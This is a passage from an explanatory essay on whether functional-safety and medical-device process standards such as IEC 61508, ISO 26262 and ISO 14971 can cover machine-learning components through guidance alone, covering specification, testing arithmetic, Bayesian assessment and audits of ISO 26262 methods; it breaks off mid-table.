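# Can existing safety standards cover machine learning with added guidance alone?

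## How process safety standards work and what guidance can add

A safety standard is a published set of rules or advice that manufacturers, test laboratories and regulators use to judge whether a product is safe enough. Committees of engineers write most international standards under two bodies, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers most other fields. Some standards set a performance that a product must reach, such as the blow a helmet has to absorb. A process standard instead prescribes how to develop and manage a product, and each developer has to work out what performance that product needs.

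Two well-known process standards are ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, and IEC 61508, on functional safety. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. When IEC (2010) replaced the 1998 text of IEC 61508 with a second edition, few safety-related products contained a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Such components now help read medical scans and steer cars. Standards committees have responded by explaining how the old process applies, adding requirements to it, or writing a new one. To judge between these responses, we need to know what the old process does and why engineers trust it.

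### A blade behind a cover

In a basic guide to IEC 61508, IEC (2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. As an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, an interlock cuts the motor's power and applies a brake, so that the blade stops before a hand can reach it. If the interlock consists of a switch and a relay, an engineer can work out completely how it behaves when a part fails, and IEC treats such low-complexity systems separately. Suppose instead that a small computer reads the cover's position and controls the brake.

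The developer starts with hazards. IEC's *The preparation of safety publications and the use of basic safety publications* (2019) uses definitions from a guide shared with ISO. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For the blade, the hazard analysis might show that the brake must act whenever the cover rises more than 5 mm, and that the blade must stop within one second. Together these requirements describe the safety function, which is meant to reach or keep a safe state when a given hazard arises.

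The developer next decides how dependable that function has to be. This depends on how badly a failure could injure the operator, from a bruise to the loss of a hand, and how often the operator lifts the cover, from many times a day to less than once a month. The developer uses both to assign a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade of required risk reduction that runs from SIL 1 to SIL 4. IEC chooses SIL 2 in the example. For a function in frequent use, SIL 2 in IEC 61508 means between one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation and one in ten million, or very roughly one in 110 to 1,100 years of continuous running. The resulting written requirement is short and specifies a distance, a time and a SIL. It applies to the whole chain of switch, circuit, motor and brake, and the developer must complete it before designing anything.

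The interlock can fail randomly or systematically, and engineers deal with the two kinds of failure quite differently. A random failure comes from wear or breakage, as when a relay contact welds shut. Engineers have failure rates for relays, so they can add up the rates and compare the sum with the target. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or production. If a programmer typed 50 mm instead of 5 mm, every machine produced would have the same fault, and a spare relay would not help. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, whose text is identical to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defines a systematic failure as one that can be removed only by changing the design, the production method or something similar.

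Engineers have no established failure rates for programmers' mistakes. Testing does not make up for this, because programmable systems are usually so complex that, as IEC concedes, engineers cannot in practice determine every failure mode or test all possible behaviour. Confidence in a system therefore has to come partly from how it was developed. Under IEC 61508, a developer who needs a higher SIL must use stricter techniques for specifying, designing, reviewing and testing. This link between rigour and safety is an engineering judgement based on decades of conventional software, and learned components challenge it more than any other part of the scheme.

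Engineers often draw the development work as a letter V, called the V-model. They work down the left arm, breaking the safety requirement into a system design, then into modules, then into code. They then work up the right arm, testing the modules, then the assembled system, then the whole machine. Each level of testing checks the level of design opposite it. For the blade machine, a module test might feed the program a cover reading of 6 mm and look for the brake command. The last test is to lift the cover on a real machine and time how long the blade takes to stop. An assessor can trace the written requirement through the design to the code that fulfils it and the test that checked it.

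The IEC 61508 lifecycle continues after the sale, through operation, maintenance, modification and disposal. A manufacturer who later fits a faster motor therefore has to go back to the analysis and check whether one second is still enough. Some developers also gather this work into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An assurance case for the blade would start with the claim that an operator can clean it safely and break that down into claims about stopping time, relay failures and software, each supported by a calculation or a test report.

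ISO 14971 follows a similar path for medical devices. As ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), the final draft of a guidance document on machine learning, summarises it, manufacturers identify hazards and hazardous situations, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them where necessary, judge the overall remaining risk, and keep collecting information once the device is in production and use. The standard has no integrity levels or graded lists of software techniques, and the manufacturer's top management sets the policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. ISO 14971 therefore prescribes much less than IEC 61508 about how to achieve safety, which matters a good deal for what guidance can add to it.

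### What makes a standard horizontal

A horizontal standard applies across many products or sectors, and narrower standards build on it. In the procedural rules for their committees, ISO/IEC (2026) define a horizontal document as one on a subject that concerns several committees and is crucial for keeping their documents coherent. Other committees have to take it into account when they write their own documents.

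IEC distinguishes three types of safety publication. A basic safety publication covers one aspect of safety across many electrotechnical products. A group safety publication covers all aspects of safety for a group of products that two or more committees share, and a product safety standard does the same for the products of a single committee. The first four parts of IEC 61508 are basic safety publications. According to the scope text of Part 4, as reproduced by the Estonian standards body EVS (2010), the requirements apply to another committee's products only where that committee refers to them or includes them in its own standard. The same text exempts medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 series. Where no sector standard exists, developers can use IEC 61508 directly.

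ISO 14971 applies across a single sector, covering every kind of medical device. ISO/IEC 23894, a guidance standard on AI risk management, covers all uses of AI, but it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives rather than the probability and severity of harm.

ISO 26262 covers only road vehicles, but it belongs in a comparison with horizontal standards because it descends from IEC 61508. *IEC 61508 (Basic Standard for Functional Safety)*, a glossary entry by the software vendor itemis, calls IEC 61508 the "parent standard" of the field. Sector standards use the sector's own terms, can simplify some requirements and add others, and usually rely on IEC 61508 for the detailed design of subsystems. The ISO 26262 committee could write for one family of products with a known environment and known accidents. If the inherited process still has gaps for learned components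 in cars, the generality of IEC 61508 is probably not the only cause.

### The blade without its cover

In a hypothetical version of the machine, the manufacturer removes the cover and uses a camera to monitor the space around the blade. A learned component checks each image for a hand near the blade, and the brake engages if it detects one.

To make the component, developers collect images, and people label each one as showing a hand or not. In training, an algorithm adjusts a model's numerical parameters until the model's outputs fit the labels on these images, which are called the training data. The developers then run the model on test data, a separate set of images not used in training. The share it gets wrong is its error rate. The two sets must be separate because a model can overfit, which means it fits its training images too closely and does badly on new ones. A single error rate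 is also of limited use for a safety function because it combines missed hands, which lead to injuries, with false alarms, which stop the machine.

A model that does well on test data can become less reliable later. In data drift, the inputs come to differ from the training data, perhaps because the lighting changes, the operators get new gloves or someone replaces the camera. In concept drift, the right answer changes while the inputs stay the same. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards text that fits the blade well, a model uses a distance sensor to judge how close an operator may safely come. The factory then speeds up the machine, and distances that used to be safe no longer are, although the sensor readings look the same. Both kinds of drift can happen without anything wearing out or breaking, even when the code is exactly what the programmers intended.

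The camera also changes the specification at the top of the V. A programmer can write down the condition "cover open by 5 mm", and a tester can reproduce it. "A hand is near the blade" is harder to define in terms of pixels, and the choice of training images now determines much of what a written specification used to define.

### Binding and explanatory text

Standards contain normative and informative text. Normative text sets the requirements that anyone claiming compliance must meet, normally using the verb "shall". It can also include recommendations ("should") and permissions ("may"), which a developer can decline and still claim compliance. Informative text provides explanations, examples or background. A developer can't fail an audit against informative text alone, but an assessor may well use it as a guide to good practice and question a developer who ignored it.

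ISO and IEC publish several types of document, and the type limits what the text may contain. An International Standard is the full product. ISO describes a Technical Specification as suited to work still under technical development, or to a subject on which immediate agreement on an International Standard is not possible. A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent market need. A Technical Report informs. The current rules from ISO/IEC set these limits:

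| Document | What it may contain | Vote needed to publish | Lifespan | Can it be horizontal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Requirements and other normative text, as well as explanation | Two thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | No fixed limit | Yes |
| Technical Specification (TS) | Normative text, but it need not hold any requirements | Two thirds of participating members voting | No fixed limit | No |
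| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | Normative text, provided it does not conflict with an International Standard | Simple majority of participating members voting | Six years at most, then conversion or withdrawal | No |
| Technical Report (TR) | Information only: no requirements, recommendations or permissions | Simple majority of participating members voting | No fixed limit | Yes |

Technical Reports cannot contain anything that looks binding, which probably affected the wording of ISO/IEC TR 5469. A standard would state that developers shall inspect a component for sources of data drift. The report states only that such components "are inspected" for these sources, and does not specify who must do it or what follows if nobody does.

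The label "Technical Specification" does not show whether a document adds requirements to an existing standard. ISO's medical draft is a Technical Specification, but it creates no new risk management process and does not expand the requirements of ISO 14971. It does make recommendations, such as including people who understand good machine learning practice and people who know the clinical workflow on the risk management team. ISO/IEC TS 22440 has a different role. In a draft scope for the third edition of IEC 61508-1, posted as BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, some AI software comes under IEC 61508 only in combination with "additional requirements" from ISO/IEC TS 22440. A Technical Specification cannot itself be horizontal, so such a reference from a horizontal standard is one way for its requirements to reach many sectors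 at once.

ISO and IEC rules distinguish between explaining a standard and changing it. A certification body that is unsure how to apply a clause can request an official clarification. The committee's officers first decide whether the request calls for a clarification or for an amendment, revision or correction of the document. Once the responsible group accepts a request, it has four weeks to answer, and the answer may not add or change any normative content. Guidance that adds no requirement is limited in much the same way. It can show a developer that an old clause covers a new case, but it cannot create an obligation where no clause covers the case.

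### Three answers and a test

Guidance alone means text that explains how existing requirements apply to machine learning without adding new ones. Supplementary requirements are new binding requirements for machine learning that are added to an existing process. A new process is written for learned systems from the start, with its own stages and kinds of evidence.

One can tell which of these a standard needs by imagining an honest, competent developer who does only what the text requires. If meeting every existing clause, read with the guidance, gives that developer adequate grounds for calling the product safe, guidance alone is enough. If not, the standard needs a new binding requirement, and the next question is whether it fits into the existing stages. A requirement to keep test data separate from training data fits easily into an existing testing stage. But if the process relies on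 a complete written specification before design starts, and nobody can write one, the sequence of stages may have to change.

"Adequate grounds" is a matter of judgement, and it would be unfair to demand proof, since no process standard proves that conventional software is safe. The grounds should reasonably be about as good as those the same standard provides for a conventional component doing the same job. The developer also has to have them before anyone gets hurt. If a camera happens never to miss a hand, it is safe, but its developer has not passed the test without a good reason to expect this beforehand.

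How much guidance can add depends on how broadly the committee worded the existing clauses. Suppose a developer trained the camera system only on bare hands, for a workshop where everyone wears gloves. Under a broad clause such as "identify the foreseeable hazards", the developer was already required to find this hazard, so guidance that mentions gloves has force without adding an obligation. Under a narrow clause that prescribes a code review and a certain coverage of program branches in testing, the developer can comply and still have a machine that does not recognise a gloved hand. Guidance may also warn about gloves in this case, but the developer can ignore it and keep the certificate.

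Broad wording can lead two assessors to read "foreseeable" differently, and a clause broad enough to cover any technology may give little help in deciding how many examples of gloved hands, in what lighting, are enough. So a standard can seem adequate because its clauses require the right evidence in principle, while in practice developers under deadline and assessors new to machine learning accept weak evidence.

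The answer can also differ within one product. In the camera system, ordinary software that moves images from the sensor to the model can go through the existing process much as the interlock program did. ISO/IEC TR 5469 similarly classifies AI technology element by element. Developers can handle class I technology with existing functional safety standards, while class II technology needs complementary requirements and methods. For class III technology, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough, so neither guidance nor a supplementary requirement would yet give the developer adequate grounds for claiming that the component is safe.

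## Theoretical arguments: specification, rigour and the limits of testing

Engineers have raised three general objections to using the established process for learned components. They concern the written specification, the link between careful development and low risk, and the amount of testing needed to show a low failure rate. Each supports an argument that guidance alone is not enough, and each has a serious reply. Parts of all three also apply to ordinary software, so we can learn little about machine learning in particular from those parts.

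### What is the specification for a pedestrian?

Soon after ISO 26262 appeared in 2011, engineers from the test company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch examined how well it suited driver assistance systems. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, starts from the V-model's dependence on its specification. If the specification leaves something out, the product can pass every later check and still be dangerous.

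They argued that the specification for perception is always incomplete. The developers of a camera-based system may have thousands of hours of driving footage labelled by people, but this covers only a tiny part of all possible driving situations, and no document defines the right answer for the rest. Module tests can show that a general-purpose model and its learning algorithm work as programmed, but not that the trained result meets the safety goal. For example, a neural network is a learned model made of many simple connected units called neurons, and testing every neuron before training would confirm only that each one works as designed.

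Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, put the difficulty as a question: what is the specification for recognising a pedestrian? A programmer might begin with an upright shape on two legs, and would then have to deal with wheelchairs, prams and someone bending down behind a parked car. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules capture human categories of this kind only in part, and that people need examples as well. The argument against guidance then looks like this:

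1. The V-model gives grounds for a safety claim only if the specification covers all the behaviour that matters for safety.
2. For a task such as recognising pedestrians, nobody can write such a specification, and training examples cover only a sample of the cases.
3. So a developer who carries out every step of the V-model, with any amount of explanation, still lacks grounds for the claim.

Salay and colleagues answer much of this argument themselves. The high-level requirement to identify pedestrians is abstract but complete, and a developer can trace it to a hazard. The developer can also write requirements for the data and check the images against them. Coverage, the share of the listed conditions that the data include, then stands in for completeness, as it already does when testers choose cases for ordinary software. Where a firm rule exists, it can serve as a partial specification.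 In their example, a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, so the system can discard anything taller.

These substitutes help unevenly. The height rule removes false detections but doesn't help when the system misses a pedestrian. Coverage includes only the conditions that somebody thought to list. For the camera over the blade, ten conditions such as glove colour, lighting and sleeve length, with five values each, give nearly ten million combinations, so the developers have to test a sample.

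Still, the first premise is too strong. Engineers use "specification" both for a rule for getting from the pixels to the answer and for a criterion for telling a right answer from a wrong one. Nobody can write the rule for pedestrians, but people can usually supply the criterion. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams. One requirement it uses as an example is to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre along the road. A tester can check this, but no current perception system meets the requirement every time, and intensive testing will always turn up violations.

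Machine learning fits the V-model worst in the middle, where each layer of design should follow from the layer above. Salay and colleagues therefore recommend that ISO 26262 relax its demand for a complete specification where the task involves perception, and that it require specifications and coverage measures for training data. These changes would preserve the V-model, but they alter the standard's binding text, which guidance can't do. Guidance alone would be enough only for a standard whose clauses leave open what form a specification must take.

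Little of this depends on learning. The clearest example in Spanfelner and colleagues is an airbag whose designers had defined an accident as a certain acceleration. A pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag opened, and an accident followed, although the software met its specification. They also describe a radar-based emergency brake that might mistake a drink can or a gully cover for a car. In their view, such insufficiencies affect almost every function, and a hand-written pedestrian detector would have them too. Conversely, a network trained to reproduce a known braking formula has a complete specification.

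One remaining difference is predictability. Designers who reduce an accident to an acceleration can work out beforehand which other events would produce that acceleration. But Spanfelner and colleagues hold that nobody can judge in advance, even in theory, what effect training will have when it fills the gaps between examples.

### From careful work to low risk

Spanfelner and colleagues proposed keeping ISO 26262 for whatever developers can specify and validating the rest statistically against an accepted rate of violations. This would be a departure for software, because ISO 26262 requires numerical failure rates only for random hardware failures. Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that RTCA/DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, includes a caution that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate. IEC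 61508 comes closer to measurement because it recommends statistical testing of software, and highly recommends it at SIL 4, but the annex that gives the test lengths is only informative.

Standards committees rely on the principle that if developers build software with adequate rigour, the remaining risk from software failure falls to an acceptable level. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) calls this the safety assurance principle. A level of rigour supports a safety claim only if the methods the standard lists for it tend to remove dangerous faults. Engineers have reason to believe that these methods do so for written code. Nobody has shown the same for training, where dangerous faults can lie in the data and the learned parameters, which methods designed for code do not reach. A developer who applies every listed method to a learned component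 has therefore not justified the safety claim, and guidance that explains the methods does not supply the missing evidence.

The best evidence for written code comes from aviation. Daniels and Tudor count 27,012 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178C and its predecessor. They know of no hull loss in passenger service attributed to such software failing to implement its requirements. The record is impressive, but it does not isolate the effect of rigour, because airliners also have redundant systems, trained pilots and thorough accident investigation, and no comparable fleet flies with carelessly written software. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) thought that certifying airliner software on such grounds fell far short of the assurance needed. In a later research agenda, *Software Reliability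 and Dependability*, they still asked for more rigour in the use of evidence about process.

A more important limit for machine learning is that the record covers only software that failed to meet its requirements. Daniels and Tudor describe several accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway, partly because the ground spoilers and thrust reversers could not deploy until both main landing gear struts registered weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software applied full nose-down trim after a sensor failure, as its requirements specified. The aviation record therefore supports rigour as a way to make code match a specification. Even if that rigour transferred perfectly to a learned component, it would not establish whether the training examples defined the right behaviour.

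Some of the rigour transfers to machine learning. The programs that collect images, run the training and execute the finished model are ordinary code, so the usual reviews and tests apply to them. Data can also be version-controlled and independently reviewed. The trained model is harder to deal with. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and the car industry, highlights two differences from classical software: learning is a random process, and data rather than instructions determine the behaviour.

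This affects inspection first. A reviewer can read the interlock program and see that it compares the cover's position with 5 mm, but can't read a neural network's parameters in the same way. Salay and Czarnecki treat this lack of interpretability as an obstacle as serious as the missing specification. They add that a readable model would help even without a specification, because any reviewer knows enough about pedestrians to notice bad logic.

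Repairing a machine learning model also differs from repairing a conventional program. A programmer who finds 50 mm in place of 5 mm can correct that number without changing the rest of the program. Retraining on slightly different images may produce a model with a quite different internal structure, so an assessor cannot simply reuse the earlier evidence. Werling and colleagues argue that the most significant constraint in applying ISO 26262 to automated driving is its premise that developers resolve every error they identify. Perception systems have infrequent but non-negligible failures that developers cannot permanently eliminate.

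Defenders of the established approach can argue that the link between rigour and safety rests on judgement for ordinary code too, and that engineers could come to trust careful data collection in the same way. This is a fair point, but the judgement about code is based on decades of experience with products, and no comparable record yet links grades of labelling quality to grades of risk. Applying the same approach to data would also require a new list of methods, which means new requirements where the present list is binding. ISO 14971 has no such list, so the objection hardly applies to it.

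Learned components have an advantage here because their errors are often common enough to count. Machine learning developers normally estimate an error rate, whereas a well-written conventional program may never fail in the laboratory. Measuring errors directly reduces the need to infer reliability from the rigour of the development process. How much this helps depends on how low an error rate testing can establish.

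### How long a failure-free test has to last

Suppose a safety function has a constant rate of *r* dangerous failures per hour, and its failures occur independently of one another. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*rT*). A developer who has seen no failure in *T* hours wants to rule out a rate of *r* or worse. If the rate were that bad, a clean run would have had a probability of at most e^(−*rT*). Setting this equal to a small number *a* and solving for *T* gives

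*T* = −ln(*a*) / *r*

and after such a test the developer can claim, with confidence 1 − *a*, that the rate is below *r*. For 95% confidence, *a* is 0.05 and −ln(*a*) is about 3. The test therefore has to last three times as long as the average interval between failures that the developer wants to claim.

For one failure in 10 million hours, the strict end of the SIL 2 band in the blade example, *T* is about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years. For one failure in 100,000 hours, the least demanding rate on the SIL scale for functions in frequent use, it is about 300,000 hours, or 34 years. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the figures in IEC 61508-7, which follow the same arithmetic and use the strict end of each band. At 95% confidence they are:

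| SIL | Failure-free hours, for a function in frequent or continuous use | The same in years | Failure-free demands, for a function in rare use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | 340 | 300 |
| 2 | 30 million | 3,400 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 300 million | 34,000 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 3 billion | 340,000 | 300,000 |

The targets in the demands column are much easier to check by testing, because an emergency shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, and engineers can simulate several thousand such occasions. According to the book chapter *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, statistical methods have succeeded in assessing the protection software of British nuclear power plants.

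A version of the formula for independent test samples gives the same column. If a model errs on each sample with probability *p*, the probability of *n* correct results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and for 95% confidence *n* has to be about 3/*p*. To show that the camera misses fewer than one hand in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 images of hands without a miss. SIL 2 requires far more images. The camera classifies ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. If one misclassified image is enough to cause an injury, one failure in 10 million hours means one dangerous error in 360 billion images, and the developer needs more than a trillion test images without such an error.

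Both formulas assume that the probability of failure stays the same. Suppose the camera processes 30,000 images of hands without a miss, which supports a claim of one miss in 10,000. The factory then buys a new kind of glove, which appears in 1% of images, and the camera misses one in ten of the hands wearing it. The overall miss rate is now at least one in 1,000, ten times the claimed rate, even though the test was sound when the developer ran it.

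The results also have to be independent. If the 30,000 images show 30 workers in 1,000 nearly identical frames each, and the model recognises a worker's gloves in either all of those frames or none, the developer has only 30 independent results. These support a claim of about one miss in ten.

Ordinary programs can violate the assumptions too. Daniels and Tudor describe a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run, and a program that cannot handle 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, that program would have run without fault for 35,040 hours and failed the next day. They conclude that the formulas seldom suit software. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples never met the conditions for using the formulas. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that a program that always fails on a certain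 input can still fail at random times if that input arrives at random. An image classifier that no longer learns and keeps no memory of earlier images fits the assumptions better in this respect than much conventional code, but the scene in front of its lens is much harder to hold constant than a counter.

### Ways around the arithmetic

A developer can shorten the testing time by running many copies at once. A thousand machines would accumulate 30 million hours in 3.4 years, although Daniels and Tudor object that running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence about the second hour. For the most critical systems, testing many copies would still take far too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a single copy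 would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies would still need 114 years.

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, then looked for ways around the problem, such as extrapolating from debugging, since a program usually fails less often as programmers remove its faults. They fitted such a trend to six experimental programs and calculated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

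Another way was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Developers also cannot show by testing that joint failures are rare enough, because that would take as long as testing the whole system.

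The same question arises with redundant sensors. In an illustration by Werling and colleagues, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses nobody, another misses one pedestrian and the third misses two. The calculated probability that the combination fails is then 1.1 in 100,000. If the developer tested the combination as a whole, supporting that figure would take about 100,000 encounters. This hundredfold reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently, and a half-hidden pedestrian in heavy rain may cause more than one of them to miss.

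If these ways around it fail, the argument from testing is:

1. The higher integrity levels stand for failure rates that no developer can demonstrate by testing before release.
2. For a learned component, no other evidence supports so low a rate.
3. So no developer has adequate grounds for claiming such a level for a learned component, however well guidance explains the process.

The first premise is arithmetic and applies to any component, however it was developed. Butler and Finelli wrote about ordinary code, and Littlewood and Strigini say the underlying problem is common to all complex systems, including those built purely in hardware. Conventional software reaches the higher levels because engineers also accept other evidence, such as development methods and, increasingly, mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. Only the second premise counts against machine learning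 in particular, and it repeats the objection about rigour.

The limits of testing also do not rule out modest reliability claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest, but they are not useless. Supporting a claim of one failure in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing, which a hundred machines can complete in about four months. A conventional monitor around the learned component may also reduce the reliability that the component itself needs.

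### Starting from what the assessor already believes

The classical formula leaves out anything the assessor knew before the test. Bayesian methods include this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believes about the failure rate, and update it with the test results. Few assessors could justify a whole distribution, so in conservative Bayesian inference they state only part of it, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. The calculation then uses the distribution that gives the least favourable answer among those that fit the statement, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) sets out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the method could make the test mileage for self-driving cars feasible if confidence is already fairly high.

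Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply the method to classifiers of the kind that self-driving cars use. Their result for failure-free operation, converted here from classifications to hours, makes the role of the prior easy to see. Let *q* be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious target *g*. The least favourable distribution puts all of that confidence exactly at *g* and all of the doubt just above *r*, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out, because a bad component there looks most like a good one. After *T* hours without failure, the odds in favour of the component are *q*·e^(−*gT*) to (1 − *q*)·e^(−*rT*). They reach 95 to 5 when

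*T* = ln(19(1 − *q*)/*q*) / (*r* − *g*)

With *r* at one failure in 10 million hours and *g* ten times lower, the required tests are:

| Prior confidence in at most one failure per 100 million hours | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence in at most one per 10 million | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million | 3,700 |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 950 |
| 94% | 2.1 million | 240 |
| 95% | None | None |

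An assessor who starts with 50% confidence has to test for slightly longer than the classical formula requires. One who starts with 90%, the value in Salako and Muhammad's example, needs a little over a quarter of the classical time. The test becomes short only as the assessor's prior confidence approaches the level the test was meant to establish.

The method can be more useful for some conventional software than for software that relies on machine learning. An assessor may judge that simple protection software has a real chance of containing no faults, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules this out for self-driving software because such software relies on imperfect machine learning. Salako and Muhammad likewise assume that the probability of error cannot fall below some minimum above zero, partly because errors persisted in a comparison of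 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets.

Failures will occur, so what the developer records about them matters. Suppose a monitor misses a danger once after a long clean run, and the assessor has assumed a lower limit only for misses and false alarms combined. The assessor must then allow for the possibility that almost all of a good monitor's errors are false alarms and that it practically never misses a danger. On that assumption, a single miss is such strong evidence against the monitor being good that the conservative confidence falls to zero, and no further clean running restores it. If the log had recorded only "a failure", the same method would have let confidence recover after a finite test, so the less detailed record makes the monitor look better. Separate lower limits for misses and false alarms also allow a recovery, but the assessor needs evidence for each limit.

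The prior also needs evidence, which Salako and Muhammad say can come from independent tests, robustness analyses, experience with comparable systems and the rigour of development. For a program that replaces a relay, an assessor can draw on decades of experience with similar products. To be 90% confident, before a camera that uses machine learning enters service, that it will fail less than once in 100 million hours, the assessor would have to trust its training about as much as engineers trust careful programming.

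## Audits of the car software standard, method by method

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software and lists dozens of development methods, from rules about variables to types of test. Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada went through the list twice, in 2017 and 2018, to assess whether a developer could use each method on a learned component. Both times they audited the first edition of the standard, which ISO published in 2011 and replaced in December 2018.

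ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Tables in Part 6 show, for each ASIL, whether a method is highly recommended, recommended, or neither. At ASIL C, for example, the only highly recommended way of handling software errors is graceful degradation, which means giving up less important functions first. At ASIL D, running independent software in parallel is also highly recommended.

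### The first count

Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in Part 6, of which 34 concern single units, the smallest pieces of software that developers design and test separately. They treated a learned component as one such unit and sorted the 34 techniques into those a developer could use directly, those that needed adapting, and those that did not apply. About 40%, or roughly 14, did not apply.

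The commentary in the second audit, by Salay and Czarnecki, gives examples from each group. Testers can measure how much memory and processor time a neural network uses, as they would for any program. Fault injection, in which testers introduce faults on purpose to see how the system responds, needs adapting. For a neural network, they can randomly alter some of the parameters. Part 6 also has ten design principles for units, such as initialising variables, limiting the use of pointers and avoiding recursion. These are instructions for programmers, so they don't apply to a trained network's parameters, which nobody programs.

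Two papers emphasize different results from the audit. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) cites the 40% of all unit-level techniques that did not apply. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that developers could use or adapt 70% of the highly recommended unit-level techniques. The two figures are compatible because they cover different sets of techniques.

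### Five problems, and the case against end-to-end learning

Salay and colleagues identified five problem areas, including the list of techniques. Another was hazards, because ISO 26262 covers those that arise from malfunctioning behaviour, but a driver who has come to trust a good steering assistant may stop watching the road and crash although nothing has malfunctioned. Learned components also have their own types of fault, which a conventional fault analysis can miss. For instance, the camera that collected the training images may have pointed at a slightly different angle from the one in the car. A further problem was that incomplete training data is used in place of a specification.

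The remaining problem was how much of the system to build with machine learning. In end-to-end learning, a single network turns raw sensor data directly into steering or braking commands. Salay and colleagues argued that developers should instead use machine learning only for individual components. ISO 26262 depends on dividing a system into parts with defined jobs, so that engineers can trace a hazard to a part and test that part. If a conventional system leaves its lane, engineers can check separately whether it misplaced the lane markings or planned a bad path. They can't do this with an end-to-end network because it has no separate lane detector to check.

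Of the 83 Part 6 methods on the second audit's list, 27 concern software architecture and 11 concern integration testing, judging by their headings. Most of these have little to apply to in a single network. Interpretability tools recover some of the missing structure. Mohseni and colleagues describe a steering network that, according to one such tool, had learned to respond to lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. They add that nobody has proved such tools complete enough for traceability, and that designers mainly use them to improve networks rather than to support a safety assessment.

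### Weighing the methods

In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki extended the audit to every requirement in Part 6. They counted 83 methods, eight more than before, probably because they now included the eight topics for coding guidelines. They also calculated how many of the verification and testing methods would still apply to a component that had no specification, or to one that people could not interpret. Verification here means checking a design or its implementation against the previous step, for example by inspection or mathematical proof, and testing means running the software.

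For each ASIL *a*, the score is

*S*(*a*) = Σ *C*(*m*) · *R*(*m*, *a*) / Σ *R*(*m*, *a*)

where both sums run over all methods *m* of the given type. *R* is 2 if the method is highly recommended at that ASIL and 1 if it is recommended, and a method with no recommendation adds nothing. *C* is 1 if developers can still use the method under the condition in question, and 0 if they can't. The score is therefore the share of the recommended methods that survives, with the highly recommended ones counting double. Salay and Czarnecki then averaged it over the four ASILs.

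Suppose a standard listed only three testing methods, with the invented weights below, and the component had no specification:

| Method | A | B | C | D | Usable without a specification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test against requirements | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Measure memory and processor use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Inject faults | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Score *S*(*a*) | 1/3 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 4/6 | |

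The average is 0.50. A plain count would give two thirds, but the lost method is the one that the standard recommends most strongly.

For the real lists, Salay and Czarnecki obtained these averages:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
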